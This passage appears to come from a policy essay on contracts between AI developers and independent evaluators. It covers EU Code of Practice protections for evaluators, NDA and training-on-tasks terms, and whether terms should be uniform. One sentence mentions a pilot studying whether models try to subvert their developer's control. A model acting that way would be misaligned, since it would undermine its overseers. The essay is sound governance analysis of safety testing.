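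Even when the duty applies, it helps auditors more than toolmakers, because an auditor could check compliance by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running a monitoring program on a model. Section 10(a)(5) requires a developer to describe its approach to third parties, but a developer could comply by describing a narrow approach. Neither provision gives a particular firm the right to do the work or keep its improvements. The invented firm's best chance may be as a subcontractor to an auditor that needs technical tests. It would then have to negotiate reuse rights with the auditor as well.

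The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more useful because it calls for tests of models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading US developers signed its safety chapter in 2025, though Meta refused to sign the Code. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

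A signatory is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and could not find anyone qualified. To qualify, evaluators must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need. A developer can therefore still offer a strict NDA and hire whichever qualified evaluator accepts it. The developer would find it harder to claim that it found nobody qualified if a competent firm had offered reasonable terms in writing, so the firm should keep a dated copy of its offer.

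The Code gives evaluators better protection once a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, and not to retaliate over testing or publication that meets certain conditions. Their disclosure rules generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

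These promises would not automatically cover the unreleased model in the invented example. But the firm could copy them into its term sheet and ask why a developer that accepts them after release cannot accept them a few weeks earlier. The developer's best answer is that leaks do more damage before release. That justifies stricter secrecy, but it has no bearing on whether the developer may train on the firm's tasks. The firm should copy the wording from the English version of the Code, which is the only official one.

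### Whether the terms should be uniform

As long as testing is mostly voluntary, uniform terms could reduce access to models. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may be less willing to take part if, for example, evaluators can take serious concerns straight to a government. A developer that dislikes one clause in a fixed contract may refuse the whole test, and the public would then learn less than under a worse contract.

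Standard terms may also suit large firms best. If an institute required every evaluator to carry $10 million of insurance and rotate its staff between assessments, a large consultancy could comply easily. But a six-person firm could not rotate anyone, and it might pay more for the insurance than it earned from the test.

The November pilots also show how much assessments differ. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's control, Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is examining the models' internals. A quarterly public report makes sense for a long assessment but not for a two-day test of a single safeguard. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum favours "fit-for-purpose" assessments, a reasonable position on access and methods.

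Most of these objections apply to a long contract with no room for changes. A short set of common terms would leave access, duration and methods to a separate schedule for each test. The insurance required could depend on how dangerous the test is, so that a firm asking a model biology questions would need less than one letting it attempt cyberattacks. Small firms might gain the most from such a template, because they can least afford lawyers to draft a new agreement for every developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest templates partly to save that cost.

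The risk of losing access is harder to dismiss. OpenAI accepted Apollo's limit on redactions though no law required it to, which suggests that evaluators can win firm terms without ending cooperation. But it did so after the Hugging Face break-in and under the accord, and a developer under less pressure might have refused. Leaving every term open to negotiation is also risky, because a developer can keep looking until it finds an evaluator that objects to nothing.

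An institute could reduce both risks by making the common terms a default that the parties may change if they publish the change. The default should let the firm keep ownership of its existing tool, say when redactions affect its conclusions, and sell improvements that contain none of the developer's secrets. It should also ban training on the firm's tasks. A developer that wanted the alert module for itself could still ask for it, but other evaluators would know about the change before they negotiated their own contracts.
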